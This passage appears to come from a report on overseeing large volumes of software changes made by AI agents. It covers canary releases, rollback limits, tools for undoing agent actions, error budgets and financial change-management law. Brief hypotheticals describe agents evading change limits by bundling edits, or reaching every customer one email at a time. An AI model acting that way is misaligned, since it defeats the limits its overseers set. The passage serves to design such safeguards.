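Gandalf then compares where the fault occurred with where each update was deployed. Suppose 100 machines have the fault, and 90 of them received update A during the period in question while 40 received update B. Gandalf rules out B because it requires an update to have reached at least 80% of the faulty machines. It also gives less weight to older rollouts, and a separate model decides whether the damage is widespread enough to stop the release. If A and B had reached the same 90 machines on the same evening, neither timing nor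 location would have separated them.

In 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in software on Azure's host machines. 92.4% of its alerts there were correct, and no bad rollout that it monitored there caused a high-impact outage. For the services that manage the cloud, it sent 39 alerts, two of them false, and missed two real faults. Li and colleagues report that it caught 99.8% of faults, but catching 37 and missing two is 94.9% by the usual definition. The higher figure probably counts all of the roughly 1,200 deployments.

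One of Gandalf's mistakes is especially relevant to cumulative risk. A faulty update deleted an important folder, with no immediate effect. Later, a customer's operating-system update failed when it tried to use the folder. Gandalf identified this second update as the cause, though it had only triggered the latent defect. Stopping the second update would have prevented some failures, but the folder would still have been missing, and later updates that needed it could have failed too.

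Gandalf is good evidence that software can separate the effects of hundreds of overlapping rollouts at a very large company. Azure's engineers had a huge amount of data, including about 600 million logged requests a day, and people rather than AI agents made the changes. A smaller company would have fewer machines with only one of two overlapping changes, so it would be harder to tell their effects apart. If agents made ten times as many changes, more of them would reach the same machines at the same time.

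### One at a time, in batches or apart

Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries can contaminate each other's measurements and make the system's state harder to follow in an emergency. AWS's guidance, as reproduced by Cloudaware, lists rapid follow-on deployments without soak time among common mistakes. If the shop ran canaries for its 200 daily changes one at a time, each could last only about seven minutes.

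The shop could also release changes in batches, or run many small canaries on separate customers. The table compares the three methods for 200 changes a day, using the same statistical settings and equal groups:

| Method | Length of each canary | Requests in each canary | Smallest rise it usually detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| One change at a time, 10% of traffic | 7 minutes | 2,200 | From 0.1% to 0.6% |
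| Batches of 25 changes, 10% of traffic | 3 hours | 54,000 | From 0.1% to 0.16% |
| 50 separate canaries, 1% of traffic each | 6 hours | 11,000 | From 0.1% to 0.26% |

Releasing changes one at a time, in a queue, makes the cause of a fault clearest, but the seven minutes each change gets is enough to detect only a sixfold rise in errors. If the shop gave each change an hour, it could release only 24 a day, and the queue would grow by 176 a day. Urgent security fixes would have to wait or jump the queue. Intercom argues that a blocked pipeline is dangerous because small changes pile up and then go out as one large, riskier batch.

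Batches give the best statistics, and testing 25 changes together may reveal conflicts between them. But if each change has a 1% chance of a detectable fault, 22% of batches will contain at least one fault, which is nearly two batches a day. Engineers can look for the faulty change by repeatedly splitting the batch in half. With 25 changes, this takes up to five more canaries, or 15 hours, which also delays the harmless changes. If two changes conflict, putting them in different halves makes the fault disappear, and the engineers may conclude that it was a fluke. A batch can also hide a harmful change, for example when one change slows down the checkout and another speeds it up by the same amount.

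Separate canaries give each change a fair test without holding up the others. But the changes don't run together until each has passed its canary, so a conflict between them first appears during the wider release. The groups may also affect each other. In one of Google's examples, a canary's response alters the same user's next request, which then goes to the control and changes the results there.

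Combining these methods probably makes sense. The shop could batch routine edits to unrelated services and run a separate long canary for each change to a component that many services share. The batches would then be easier to split, and the changes most likely to conflict would get the most attention.

### False alarms

The more comparisons a canary makes, the more often one of them looks bad by chance. A test at the usual 5% significance level falsely shows a worsening 2.5% of the time and an improvement the other 2.5%. If a canary uses 12 independent measures, a harmless release has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. At 200 releases a day, that would stop about 52 harmless ones.

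Real measures tend to move together, so the true number would be lower. Engineers can also demand stronger evidence by dividing the 5% by 12. The chance of a false alarm then falls back to about 2.5% per release, but the canary needs about 41,000 requests in each group, instead of 23,500, to detect a doubling of the error rate.

Stripe checks each gradual release against 55,000 measures, and deploys one of its core services about 400 times on a typical day. Even if the measures were independent and each gave a false alarm only once in a million releases, about 5% of harmless releases would trigger a false alarm, or about 21 a day. Stripe doesn't publish its thresholds, so its actual false-alarm rate could be much lower or higher.

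An often-repeated figure shows why the rate matters. In one year, Stripe released its payment software 5,978 times and automatically rolled back 1,100 of those releases, or 18%, according to paddo. He gives no date, but the figure is probably from around December 2021, because Stripe's homepage that month, *Payments infrastructure for the internet*, gave an average of 16 releases a day, or about 5,800 a year.

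All 1,100 rollbacks may have stopped harmful releases, or hundreds may have been false alarms, and paddo notes that Stripe has never said how many were false. The 18% isn't comparable with the 1.6% of changes that caused incidents at British financial firms, because a release can fail a canary without causing an incident. Stripe could learn more by sending a sample of the stopped releases through again unchanged. If most passed the second time, many of the first alarms were probably false, or the faults were too rare for the canary to detect reliably.

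False alarms waste engineers' time, and Google warns that operators may also ignore or disable a canary that is too noisy. At Azure, one team asked to bypass a stop by Gandalf because, in its experience, the failures had nothing to do with its update. Gandalf stopped the release again at the next stage, and the team then found that the update was at fault.

Stripe's recent record suggests that frequent releases and high reliability are compatible. In 2026 the company said that its critical services had been available 99.9996% of the time in the previous year, when it merged well over a thousand production pull requests a day (Stripe's *Opening remarks and product keynote*). That equals about two minutes of complete downtime a year. Stripe also runs around 1.4 million tests on each change and has staff on call day and night, so companies without that investment can't assume they would do as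 well.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Canaries work best when harm shows up as errors. The harm behind the weeks of complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 was less visible, because the tool kept responding while the quality of its work declined. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives enough dates to reconstruct the timeline of the three changes that caused the decline.

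Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning on 4 March because some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen. Its tests had shown slightly worse results but much shorter delays, which it considered a good trade. It reversed the change on 7 April. The faulty clearing of old reasoning lasted from 26 March to 10 April, and the instruction to be less wordy lasted from 16 to 20 April. InfoQ calls the three changes overlapping, but only the first two were live at the same time, for 12 days. Quality fell again six days after Anthropic fixed the second problem.

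At least one of the changes was live on 41 of the 47 days between 4 March and 20 April, so comparing one week with the week before would mostly have meant comparing two degraded versions.

Overlapping changes can hide a fault as well as cause one. The clearing bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and Anthropic's own use of the product. Two unrelated experiments then made it harder to reproduce. One, which ran only inside the company, changed how messages were queued. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the version that customers used. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

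The wordiness instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found a 3% drop on one test only after it used a broader set of tests and removed lines from the instructions one by one. If a model's success rate on coding tasks fell from 60% to 57%, a company would need about 4,200 tasks per version to detect the drop reliably.

Fortune (2026) reported that several customers had meanwhile cancelled their subscriptions, and that an AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

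Anthropic has promised longer soak times, gradual rollouts and broader tests for any change that might make the model less capable. It also wants more of its staff to use exactly the same version as the public. paddo takes these promises as an admission that the original changes had no staged rollout. The postmortem doesn't confirm this, since it never describes how Anthropic released them.

paddo also doubts that gradual release would have helped, because showing a change to 5% of users for six hours reveals nothing if the complaints arrive three weeks later. That is right about a canary that counts only errors. The clearing bug also appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, so a one-hour canary would have ended before most users could trigger it. But Anthropic believes the bug also made customers use up their allowances faster, because the system had to process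 more text again from scratch. A canary that ran for a day and compared this extra processing might well have found the problem without a single complaint.

### What a canary can't see

Some faults depend on how much of the system has changed. Suppose a new version of the checkout makes 30% more database requests than the old one. In a 1% canary, it adds 0.3% to the database's load, which nobody notices. When every customer has it, the load is 30% higher and the database may fail. If the database slows down during the rollout, it slows both versions equally, so comparing them shows no difference.

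Time of day matters for the same reason. Google says that performance faults usually appear only under heavy load, so a canary run at four in the morning is unlikely to reveal them. The load that exposed Microsoft's dormant defect did not come until months after the release. Artificial traffic can help, but it may not resemble what customers do, and sending fake orders to a live billing system could charge real cards.

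Brooker (2022), an engineer, argues that even a perfectly safe release process would leave some of this risk, because a new component can change how the whole system behaves and tests can't cover every condition it will meet in production. A fault that affects one request in a million has about a 2% chance of appearing in a canary of 23,500 requests.

Gradual releases can also miss harm that appears late. Most catastrophic faults at Azure appeared within an hour of a release, but one faulty network update caused crashes between 24 and 72 hours afterwards. Longer soak times would catch more of these faults but also put more changes in flight at once. If the company with 200 changes a day lengthened its rollouts from five days to ten, it would have 2,000 changes in flight instead of 1,000, and each fault would have more possible causes.

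Gandalf avoids part of this trade-off by monitoring for 30 days while the rollout continues. A fault that appears late may already have reached more customers, but engineers still have a good chance of tracing it to the right change. Thirty days would still have been too short for Microsoft's July update, and no practical soak time would catch the shop's time-zone mistake before the clocks changed in March.

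A canary also can't test a change that bypasses it. GitHub had a run of incidents in February 2026 that paddo attributes almost entirely to configuration, including a cache setting, a permissions change and a faulty network configuration.

Sending these changes through the same stages would slow emergency fixes, but the stages can be short. The oversized file that crashed Cloudflare's software in November 2025 caused such obvious errors that a one-minute trial on a few busy machines would probably have caught it.

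## When can a change not be undone?

A staged rollout limits the damage from a bad change only if engineers can return the affected machines to a working state. They usually can soon after a release, but doing so becomes harder as later changes build on the bad one. Some effects, such as a sent email, are permanent from the start.

### Five ways to go back

| Method | Rough speed | What it needs |
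|---|---|---|
| Redeploy the previous version | Seconds to an hour | An old version that can read the data the new one has written |
| Revert one code change | Minutes to hours, for a new build, tests and release | No later change that depends on it |
| Switch off a feature flag | Seconds | A switch that a developer built in beforehand, and an old path that still works |
| Restore data | Minutes to days | A clean, separate copy, and a way to recover whatever customers entered since |
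| Make a correcting change | Minutes to weeks | Someone who understands the fault |

How quickly a company can redeploy depends on how it releases software. AWS's *Use staggered deployment and release strategies* describes replacing at most a third of the machines at a time, and a fast rollback goes through the same steps. With a blue-green deployment, the old version keeps running on a second full set of machines, so engineers only have to redirect traffic to it. AWS calls this nearly instant, but it doubles the infrastructure cost while both sets exist.

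Engineers often choose not to roll back a change. In *Failures and Fixes* (2020), a small study of incident response, deploying a fix helped resolve seven incidents and rolling back helped resolve five. In one case, the responders left a recent deployment in place because they couldn't see how it could have caused the problem. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that rollback was the remedy in 15.2% of incidents, though many of the others probably didn't start with a change.

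At Amazon, the most common obstacle to a rollback is a change in how programs store or exchange data, according to AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*. If a new version starts to compress the files it saves, the old version can't read them. A rollback then causes an outage even if neither version has a bug.

### Three changes to one table

Suppose the online shop keeps phone numbers exactly as customers type them, in a database column called "phone". Its courier wants country codes, so agents make three changes in a week:

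- A adds an empty column, "full_phone".
- B copies the existing numbers into it, with country codes, and makes the checkout use the new column instead of the old one.
- C removes "phone", which nothing uses any more.

The courier's system then rejects the new numbers, and the team wants the old arrangement back. Reverting A alone would delete "full_phone", which now holds the only live copy of every number, and the checkout would fail because B still makes it write there. Reverting B alone would make the checkout use "phone" again, but C has removed that column. Reverting C alone would restore "phone" as an empty column, because the code history contains the column's definition but not its data.

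The team has to undo C by restoring the old column and copying the numbers back, then undo B by returning the checkout to the old column, then undo A by deleting the new column. Each of the other five orders breaks the checkout at some point. Even the right order can lose information. If a customer typed "ring after six" next to the number and the conversion dropped those words, they now exist only in a backup.

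Microsoft's *Advocating for Uptime* (2026) recommends a slower route with six phases. The team adds the new column, makes the application write to both columns, copies the old rows across in small batches, moves readers to the new column, stops writing to the old one and finally removes it. During the first four phases, the shop can go back to the old column without losing data because it stays up to date. A week into the fifth phase, the old column lacks a week of new numbers, but the team can still copy them back. Removing the old column can't be undone, so Microsoft advises checking first for forgotten reports and scheduled jobs that still read it.

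Amazon changes data formats in two releases. Engineers first release a version that can read both formats but still writes the old one, and usually wait a few days before releasing a version that writes the new one. They can roll back either release by itself but not both, because the original software can't read anything written in the new format.

These waits are easy to skip. An agent assigned to remove unused columns could propose C within minutes of B going live, and every test would pass.

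### How volume closes the way back

Suppose one in 100 later changes to a service depends on a particular earlier one. If the service receives five changes a day, there is a 30% chance that at least one of the changes made in the following week depends on the earlier one. At 50 changes a day, the chance is 97%. To undo the earlier change, engineers then have to find the dependent changes and revert them too, in the right order, or write a fix instead.

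Engineers could return the whole service to an earlier version, but that removes every change made since. If they discover a fault after three days, they lose 15 changes at a rate of five a day, or 150 at 50 a day. If 1% of changes are security fixes, the chance of reopening at least one security hole is 14% at the slower rate and 78% at the faster one. AWS says engineers should be able to compare the source code and library versions of the two releases when deciding whether to go back. They could also add the security fixes to the old version, but they would then be releasing an untested combination.

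The saved version that engineers would restore may also be faulty. Azure Front Door, the Microsoft service that failed on 29 October 2025, keeps a "last known good" copy of its settings. The faulty settings took effect only after a delay, so they passed every health check, spread through a staged rollout and, according to Microsoft, also updated the last known good copy. The technology news site The Stack reports that Microsoft blocked further configuration changes and deployed what it called a last known good configuration. This was presumably an older or repaired copy. Microsoft also had to reload settings across its worldwide network.

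A rollback is itself a change and can fail like any other. Amazon's DynamoDB engineers found that a rollback can leave the system in a different state from the one before the release, and that teams often forget to test rollbacks (paper quoted in Willison, 2022). The engineers now roll the software back on purpose and test it before every deployment.

Even a small change can be unsafe to roll back. In an example from AWS, two servers signal each other every five seconds to show that they are working, and a developer changes the interval to ten. While both versions are running, during the release and again during the rollback, servers with the old version wait five seconds, receive nothing and close healthy connections. AWS once missed faults of this kind because its test environment had only one server per service, so the two versions never ran together. A successful test also applies only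 to the system as it was that day. The shop could have safely reverted B only until C went live.

### Effects that remain

Restoring the software doesn't undo its effects on the outside world. Deleted data is lost if the only backups were deleted with it. PocketOS avoided this only because its hosting company managed to recover the volume. People who have read a message can still remember it after the sender deletes it. The shop can refund a double payment, but by then the customer may have missed a rent payment. It can replace a leaked password, but it can't make a leaked medical record private again.

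paddo adds mobile apps, since a company can't take a faulty version back from the phones that have installed it, and web pages of which other servers have already stored copies.

Many effects can be undone only for a limited time or only in part. *NaSh* (2025), a design for a command-line tool that uses a language model, notes that some online services allow an action to be undone only within a time limit, while others reverse the action but keep the fee. It proposes that every service report these terms whenever a program calls it. If an agent's request passes through three services with limits of an hour, a day and a week, the agent would learn that it has an hour to undo the whole request.

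### A defect found in November

A defect found months later, like the one behind Microsoft's November outage, is usually too old for a rollback. The delay is even more of a problem when the defect has affected stored data. Suppose a change in July makes the shop overcharge some customers by a few pence in tax, and an accountant notices in November. By then, at 50 changes a day, the service has changed about 6,000 times, and the July version probably wouldn't run on the current database. Restoring the July backup would lose all later orders, and every recent backup contains the wrong amounts.

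The team has no recent change to reverse, so it has to fix the calculation, find the affected orders, work out the right amounts and send refunds. To find the orders, it needs a record of which version handled each one. The refunds are also payments, so a mistake in the correction would have more effects that nobody can undo.

If the defect is latent, the team can sometimes remove its trigger before fixing the defect itself. For example, adding servers or temporarily limiting traffic would restore a service that fails only under heavy load. The defect would remain, but the engineers would have time to write and test a fix.

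### Can software undo an agent's actions?

Researchers are building tools to undo agents' changes, though few have made much progress. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents' memory and stored state, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any form of rollback. Methods that undo effects outside the agent's own system were rarer still.

One approach is to log each action with a way to reverse it. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) does this for agents that repair cloud services. The system blocks any action that has no undo, and it replaces some deletions with moves to a backup volume. After each attempted repair, it scores the service by its alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines. If the score is worse than before, it reverses the logged actions, starting with the latest.

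Using GPT-4o, the system solved nine of 13 test problems when it could undo failed repairs and retry, three when it could retry but not undo, and two when it had only one attempt. A failed repair evidently left the service harder to fix. The test is small and the model is old, but the benefit of starting each attempt from a clean state probably doesn't depend on the model.

The guarantee has two gaps that matter for live systems. First, it applies only before and after an attempt, so users would be exposed to any problems during it. In one of the paper's examples, the severity score rises from 15 to 30 before the undo brings it back down. Second, the design allows only one agent to make changes at a time, whereas a company with many agents has many making changes at once.

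Snapshots, which save the whole state at one moment, have more trouble when several writers are making changes. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's working memory and environment together, so that the agent can try again with information from the failed attempt. But if a colleague has edited the same file in the meantime, restoring the old copy erases that edit. In *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), this happened in all eight trials with a later edit. In the four trials where the edits were in different paragraphs, a merge tool removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. When both had changed the same line, the tool left the decision to a person.

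Waghmare and Sufi also tested an undo command in Git, the standard tool for recording changes to code. After a colleague had added a newer change, the command removed that change from the history and kept the agent's. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes giving each agent's task an identifier that every file, database and service would record, so that a coordinating program could reverse that task alone. The paper describes coordinated rollback across such a mix of systems as an unsolved problem.

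A third approach is to delay actions that can't be reversed. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) groups an agent's tool calls into a transaction, a set of actions that should take effect together or not at all. When an agent books a trip, the system makes the reservations at once because it can cancel them, but holds the confirmation email until the whole booking has succeeded. In 500 trials where the email should not have gone out, Atomix sent none, while a system that relied on corrections afterwards sent 400. When the researchers wrongly labelled the email as reversible, Atomix sent 300, so the protection depends on someone classifying each tool correctly.

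Atomix had less of an advantage in recovering from faults. When 30% of tool calls failed, agents completed 17 of 30 tasks cleanly with it and 16 of 30 with a simpler method that replays work from a checkpoint. It also cannot guarantee that two irreversible actions either both happen or both don't. For example, if one email is sent and the second fails, the first cannot be recalled.

All of these tools depend on accurate information about what happened, which an agent sometimes lacks. If a payment succeeds but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, an agent that tries again charges the customer twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this problem with two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. The models completed 79% of tasks under normal conditions. With simple retries after a lost confirmation, they recovered in 21% of the cases they could otherwise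 handle, and 58% of all trials produced a duplicate effect.

An ordinary engineering fix, making the receiving services recognise and ignore repeated requests, raised recovery to 97%. Changes that stopped halfway were much harder to recover from. On four tasks of this kind, agents that only retried never recovered. Agents that first checked the state of the system recovered in 26% of cases, but all of those recoveries were on one task. On the other three, they either couldn't see the half-finished state or had no permitted way to repair it.

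### When may an agent act alone?

A simple rule would let an agent act without approval whenever its action is reversible. Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes on this basis:

| Class | Default |
|---|---|
| No effect | Act |
| Fully restorable | Act, then notify someone |
| Correctable at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| Hard to recover | Ask every time |
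| Irreversible | Never act alone |

The labels are less certain than they appear in the table. One author, with AI help, rated 148 tools and agreed with the existing label on only 75. In another test, undoing a supposedly restorable Git action lost the record of an unfinished merge. A company should therefore require a recent, successful test of the undo on a realistic copy of the system, including a case where someone else has made a later change. It should repeat the test when the surrounding system changes, because an action can become irreversible even if the action itself stays the same.

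A change can do serious harm even when the team has tested how to reverse it. Suppose an agent tightens the shop's fraud filter, and the new setting rejects every card. The team has practised restoring the old setting, which works and takes one minute. But the shop normally takes 50 payments a second, averaging £40 each, so it loses £2,000 of sales every second. If the team needs four minutes to notice the problem and one to reverse it, the shop loses £600,000. Some customers will come back later, but the rule would still have let the agent make this change alone.

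Waghmare and Sufi themselves warn that reversibility can't replace a judgment of severity. The harm from a mistaken action is roughly

h × (d + u) + L

where h is the harm per minute while the change is live, d is the time needed to notice it, u is the time needed to undo it, and L is the harm that remains afterwards. A test of the undo measures u and reveals part of L, but gives no information about h or d. A better rule would let an agent act alone only if a recent test of the undo succeeded and this total, on pessimistic assumptions, stays below a limit that the company has chosen. The fraud filter would fail for the whole shop. If the agent could apply it to only 1% of payments, the same mistake would cost about £6,000, which the company might accept.

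Actions that can't be undone need a separate decision, based on L. Forbidding all of them would block useful work. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, tested a gate that blocks an agent's action unless it can find a good enough way to reverse it. Average task scores improved in only eight of 18 combinations of model and type of work, and stronger models often did worse. On retail tasks, one model's score fell from 0.46 to 0.21. The scores don't measure how much harm the gate prevented, so it might still be worthwhile where mistakes do serious harm.

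An order confirmation can't be unsent, but a wrong one sent to a single customer does little harm, so a shop could reasonably let an agent send order confirmations on its own. A person should approve a message to every customer. Any limit on how many customers an agent can email without approval would have to count recipients across separate messages, or the agent could reach every customer one email at a time.

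## How can the total amount of change be overseen?

Each change an agent makes can follow every rule while the total harm grows, so a company has to add up separate changes, just as it has to add up separate messages to limit how many customers an agent may email. The best-established way to add up changes is the error budget, the amount of unreliability a service may have in a period before its team has to restrict changes.

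### How many changes does 99.9% allow?

The idea comes from Google. Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives*, a talk featuring a Google speaker, credits Ben Treynor Sloss, the founder of Google's site reliability engineering, with the insight that 100% reliability is the wrong target for nearly everything. Each further improvement costs much more than the last, and users may not notice it. Google's *Embracing Risk* explains that someone whose phone works 99% of the time can't tell a 99.99% reliable service from a 99.999% reliable one.

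A company chooses an uptime target, such as 99.9%, and treats the other 0.1% as a budget for downtime. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so the service may be down for 43.2 minutes in that period. Teams can keep releasing changes as long as some of the budget remains.

If B is the budget in minutes, p the probability that a change fails and m the average downtime from a failure, the budget covers on average

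N = B / (p × m)

changes. If a bad change costs five minutes and 0.1% of changes are bad, each change uses 0.005 minutes on average, and the budget covers 8,640 changes, or 288 a day. Other inputs give very different answers:

| Share of changes that fail | Changes covered if a failure lasts five minutes | Changes covered if a failure lasts an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 86,400 | 7,200 |
| 0.1% | 8,640 | 720 |
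| 1% | 864 | 72 |

Errors in the estimated failure rate and outage length multiply. If the true failure rate is twice the estimate and outages last three times as long as estimated, the budget covers 1,440 changes instead of 8,640. The budget also has to cover failures that changes don't cause. Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes. If changes may use only 70% of the budget, it covers about 6,050 of them under the original estimates.

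Even with the right inputs, a team that makes all 8,640 changes will exceed its failure budget in about half of all months if failures are independent. It should expect 8.64 failures, and the ninth exceeds the budget. To exceed the budget in only one month in 20, the team would have to stop at about 4,700 changes.

The average downtime also hides rare, long outages. Suppose 99 failures in 100 last one minute and the other lasts 401 minutes. The average is five minutes, so the formula still allows 8,640 changes. In about 11 months out of 12, the service uses only about nine minutes of its budget. In the remaining month, it uses more than nine times the budget. A manager who had seen only good months would estimate m at one minute and conclude that the team could make 43,200 changes a month. At that volume, the chance of a 401-minute outage is about 35% every month.

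Some faults do harm without causing downtime. In one of Google's examples, a fault in a contacts app shows one user's private contacts to another. Every request succeeds, so the fault uses none of the error budget. Taking the whole service down during the repair would use some of it, yet Google would consider that the right choice. A company needs separate limits for leaked data, wrong payments and other harm of this kind.

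### Pausing when the budget runs out

Thurgood's policy for an imaginary game service uses a budget to control changes. If the service has exceeded that budget over the previous four weeks, the team halts all changes except security fixes and repairs to the most urgent faults until the service is back within its target.

After one very long outage, this pause could last four weeks, because the outage counts toward the total until it is four weeks old. At 288 changes a day, about 8,000 changes would be waiting by then, all tested on a system that was up to a month out of date. Google Cloud (2018) describes a freeze on new features as a last resort, to be used if earlier efforts have not made the service reliable enough.

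Google considers it more effective to slow releases, or roll them back, when the budget is nearly used up. For example, a team could halve its daily limit when half the budget is gone. This leaves fewer changes waiting and warns engineers while they can still act. But any rule based on measured downtime reacts too late to a latent defect, which uses none of the budget until something triggers it.

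A team can also escape a pause by lowering its target. Google acknowledges that teams may do this when they have trouble launching features. This can be sensible when the old target was stricter than users needed. But moving from 99.9% to 99.5% raises the budget from 43 minutes to 216, which allows five times as many changes without making any of them safer. Someone outside the team should have to approve the lower target.

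Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), halted non-essential IT changes at DBS, the country's largest bank, for six months from November 2023 after repeated outages. DBS (2024) reported that it had used the pause to simplify its systems, remove single points of failure and tighten change management. Two days after MAS announced that it would not extend the pause, the bank's online services failed again. Tan (2024), in *MAS to ensure DBS identifies root cause of recent disruptions*, reported that they recovered in about two hours, compared with eight to 12 hours for the 2023 outages.

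The faster recovery is encouraging, but one bank's experience isn't enough to separate the effect of fewer changes from that of six months of repairs. The cause of the new outage was also not public at the time. One of the 2023 outages began with a cooling fault in a data centre, which limiting software changes would not have prevented.

MAS kept another penalty in place, a requirement for DBS to hold extra capital (Ang, 2024, *DBS may resume non-essential banking activities but higher capital buffer stays*). Tan puts the amount at about S$1.6 billion. MAS will lift the requirement when the bank has shown that it can keep its services available. This requirement makes unreliability expensive and leaves the bank to decide how many changes it can safely make.

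### Limiting changes before they do harm

A rate limit restricts changes before anything has failed. The release system might give a service 50 permits a day, so a fifty-first change would wait until the next day. The system could instead limit how many changes are being rolled out at once, by issuing a permit when a rollout starts and taking it back when the rollout ends. With 1,000 permits and five-day rollouts, about 200 changes can start each day.

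An in-flight limit is better for preventing conflicts, because halving it removes about three-quarters of the possible pairs of changes. It also leaves engineers fewer changes to investigate when something breaks. However, a team can get its permits back sooner by cutting the soak time. If it shortens rollouts from five days to two and a half, it can release twice as many changes under the same limit, but has half the time to notice a fault in each. The company therefore also has to set a minimum soak time.

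When a permit starts also matters. A limit of one change at a time to the checkout's connection settings would have prevented the outage caused by the longer timeout and the smaller pool, but only if each permit lasted from review to the end of the rollout. The second agent would then have waited until the five-second timeout was live, and its reviewer would have found that the checkout needed 250 connections instead of 100. If permits had started at rollout, the reviewer would have approved the smaller pool based on the old timeout before the second agent needed a permit.

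No published trial seems to compare similar services with and without such limits, so the case for them rests mainly on arithmetic. The limits are also easy to evade. An agent can stay under a limit on pull requests by putting ten edits into one, and changing a one-line setting that affects every customer barely counts toward a limit on lines of code.

A company could instead charge each change's expected downtime, p × m, against the budget. A change with a 0.1% chance of a five-minute outage would use 0.005 minutes of the budget, and one with a 2% chance of an hour's outage would use 1.2 minutes, as much as 240 of the safer changes. Combining edits into one change would then not reduce the total charged, if the estimates were right. But risk scores miss many harmful changes, so the company would still have to compare the total charged with the actual downtime.

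### Separate budgets and smaller failures

A limit for the whole company can leave one part of it overloaded. Suppose ten groups of services share a limit of 1,000 changes a month. If each group makes 100, there are 49,500 pairs of changes within the groups. If the payments group makes 910 and the others make ten each, there are about 414,000. A separate limit for each group prevents this, because the payments group can't use the allowance of groups that make few changes.

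Google already sets different reliability targets for different needs. In 2006, it gave YouTube a lower availability target than its office software because YouTube was changing quickly. It can also run the same database on separate groups of machines for users who need fast answers and users who need cheap bulk processing. These targets don't limit the amount of change, but they show that a large company can manage several at once.

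Deciding which services belong together is difficult. Before November 2025, Cloudflare would probably not have put its database permissions and its bot detector in the same group. Shared components also need their own, stricter budgets, and the teams that run them may become a bottleneck for other teams.

Each failure uses less of the budget if it reaches fewer users. A five-minute failure that reaches only 1% of users is equivalent to 0.05 minutes of full downtime. If 0.1% of changes fail this way, the budget would cover 864,000 changes.

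If each new version goes to the same 1% of users first, they experience all 864 failures. They lose 4,320 minutes, or three days, a month, while the service as a whole still meets its 99.9% target. The company can avoid this by choosing a different group each time or by giving each group of customers its own budget. Keeping groups separate costs money for extra machines, and it fails if the groups share a hidden dependency.

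### Reviewing the combined effect

Limits can't show whether a hundred individually harmless changes have left a system fragile, so engineers have to examine the changes together from time to time. They can do this without rereading every change. It is often quicker to check the margins that many small changes can use up, such as spare capacity, free connections and the time needed to restore a backup.

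For example, a monthly review could have compared the capacity of the shop's payment service with the demand it could face after a short interruption. This would have revealed the danger of the two 10% cuts in minutes. When agents are busy, a review after every 100 changes would be better, since they might make thousands of changes in a month.

Teams also need to review incidents together. Under Thurgood's policy, a single incident requires a postmortem if it uses more than 20% of the four-week error budget, which is about eight minutes of downtime for a 99.9% availability target. Nine five-minute outages could therefore use up the whole budget without any of them requiring a postmortem. A second rule partly closes this gap. If one class of outage uses more than 20% of a quarter's budget, the team has to make it a top priority in the next quarter. Six five-minute outages of the same kind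 would trigger this rule.

Someone still has to recognise that the six are alike, and most teams would not think of "too many changes" as a category. Amazon identified a trend across incidents in a briefing note before its March 2026 meeting, but someone removed the note's reference to AI before the discussion. A review is more useful if people outside the teams concerned choose the categories and keep the earlier drafts.

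### What Amazon and Cloudflare changed

The Decoder, following the Financial Times, reported that junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon now needed a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted code change. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had no such requirement. Other reported measures are less specific to AI. According to Roytburg, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the online store's infrastructure, promised "controlled friction" for deployments to the store's most critical parts in a note to staff that CNBC obtained. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes a temporary return of human and procedural checks.

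These accounts are compatible if Amazon added checks to important systems without a special rule for AI. Its cloud business had separately required peer review for production access after the Cost Explorer interruption in December 2025. Most of these measures still apply to one change at a time. They may also reduce the number of changes by slowing people down, but Amazon hasn't published the number of changes or incidents before and after, so outsiders can't tell whether the measures worked.

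Cloudflare had outages on 18 November and 5 December 2025. The second affected 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. Both followed configuration changes that Cloudflare had sent to its whole network at once. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) set out a repair programme that took priority over all other work.

By spring 2026, Cloudflare had built a system called Snapstone, which packages configuration changes, releases them gradually and reverses them automatically if measurements worsen. If a service can't read a new file, it now keeps using the old one where possible. The company runs separate copies of some services for different groups of customers and sends new versions to non-paying customers first. It also introduced reliability targets for all services, a company-wide changelog and mandatory engineering rules. AI reviewers check all code against those rules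 and send possible violations to a person.

Cloudflare says this work would have prevented both outages. That's believable, because a staged rollout would have revealed such obvious failures early, but it tests the repairs only on the two cases the company designed them for. The programme also doesn't appear to limit the total number of changes. In one week, Cloudflare started more than 50 deployments of Workers, its service for running customers' programs, and many overlapped. The company now updates its least critical groups faster and more often than before. It chose to make failures smaller and to record changes in one place, which may well be better than making fewer changes. However, the record helps only if someone uses it to look for combinations of changes.

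Neither company's published measures include a ceiling on how many changes AI agents may make.

### What financial law requires

The most detailed legal duties on change management apply to banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU. They come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which is unrelated to Google's DORA research programme. Article 9(4)(e), as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 9.4(e)*, requires firms to record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify all changes to their IT systems in a controlled way.

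The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) adds the details. Its introduction states that changes carry inherent risks "regardless of their scale", so a firm can't exempt an edit just because it is short. Under Article 17, firms must:

- keep the people or departments that approve changes independent of those that request and make them;
- document each change's purpose, scope, timeline and expected outcome;
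- plan how to abandon a change or recover from a failed one;
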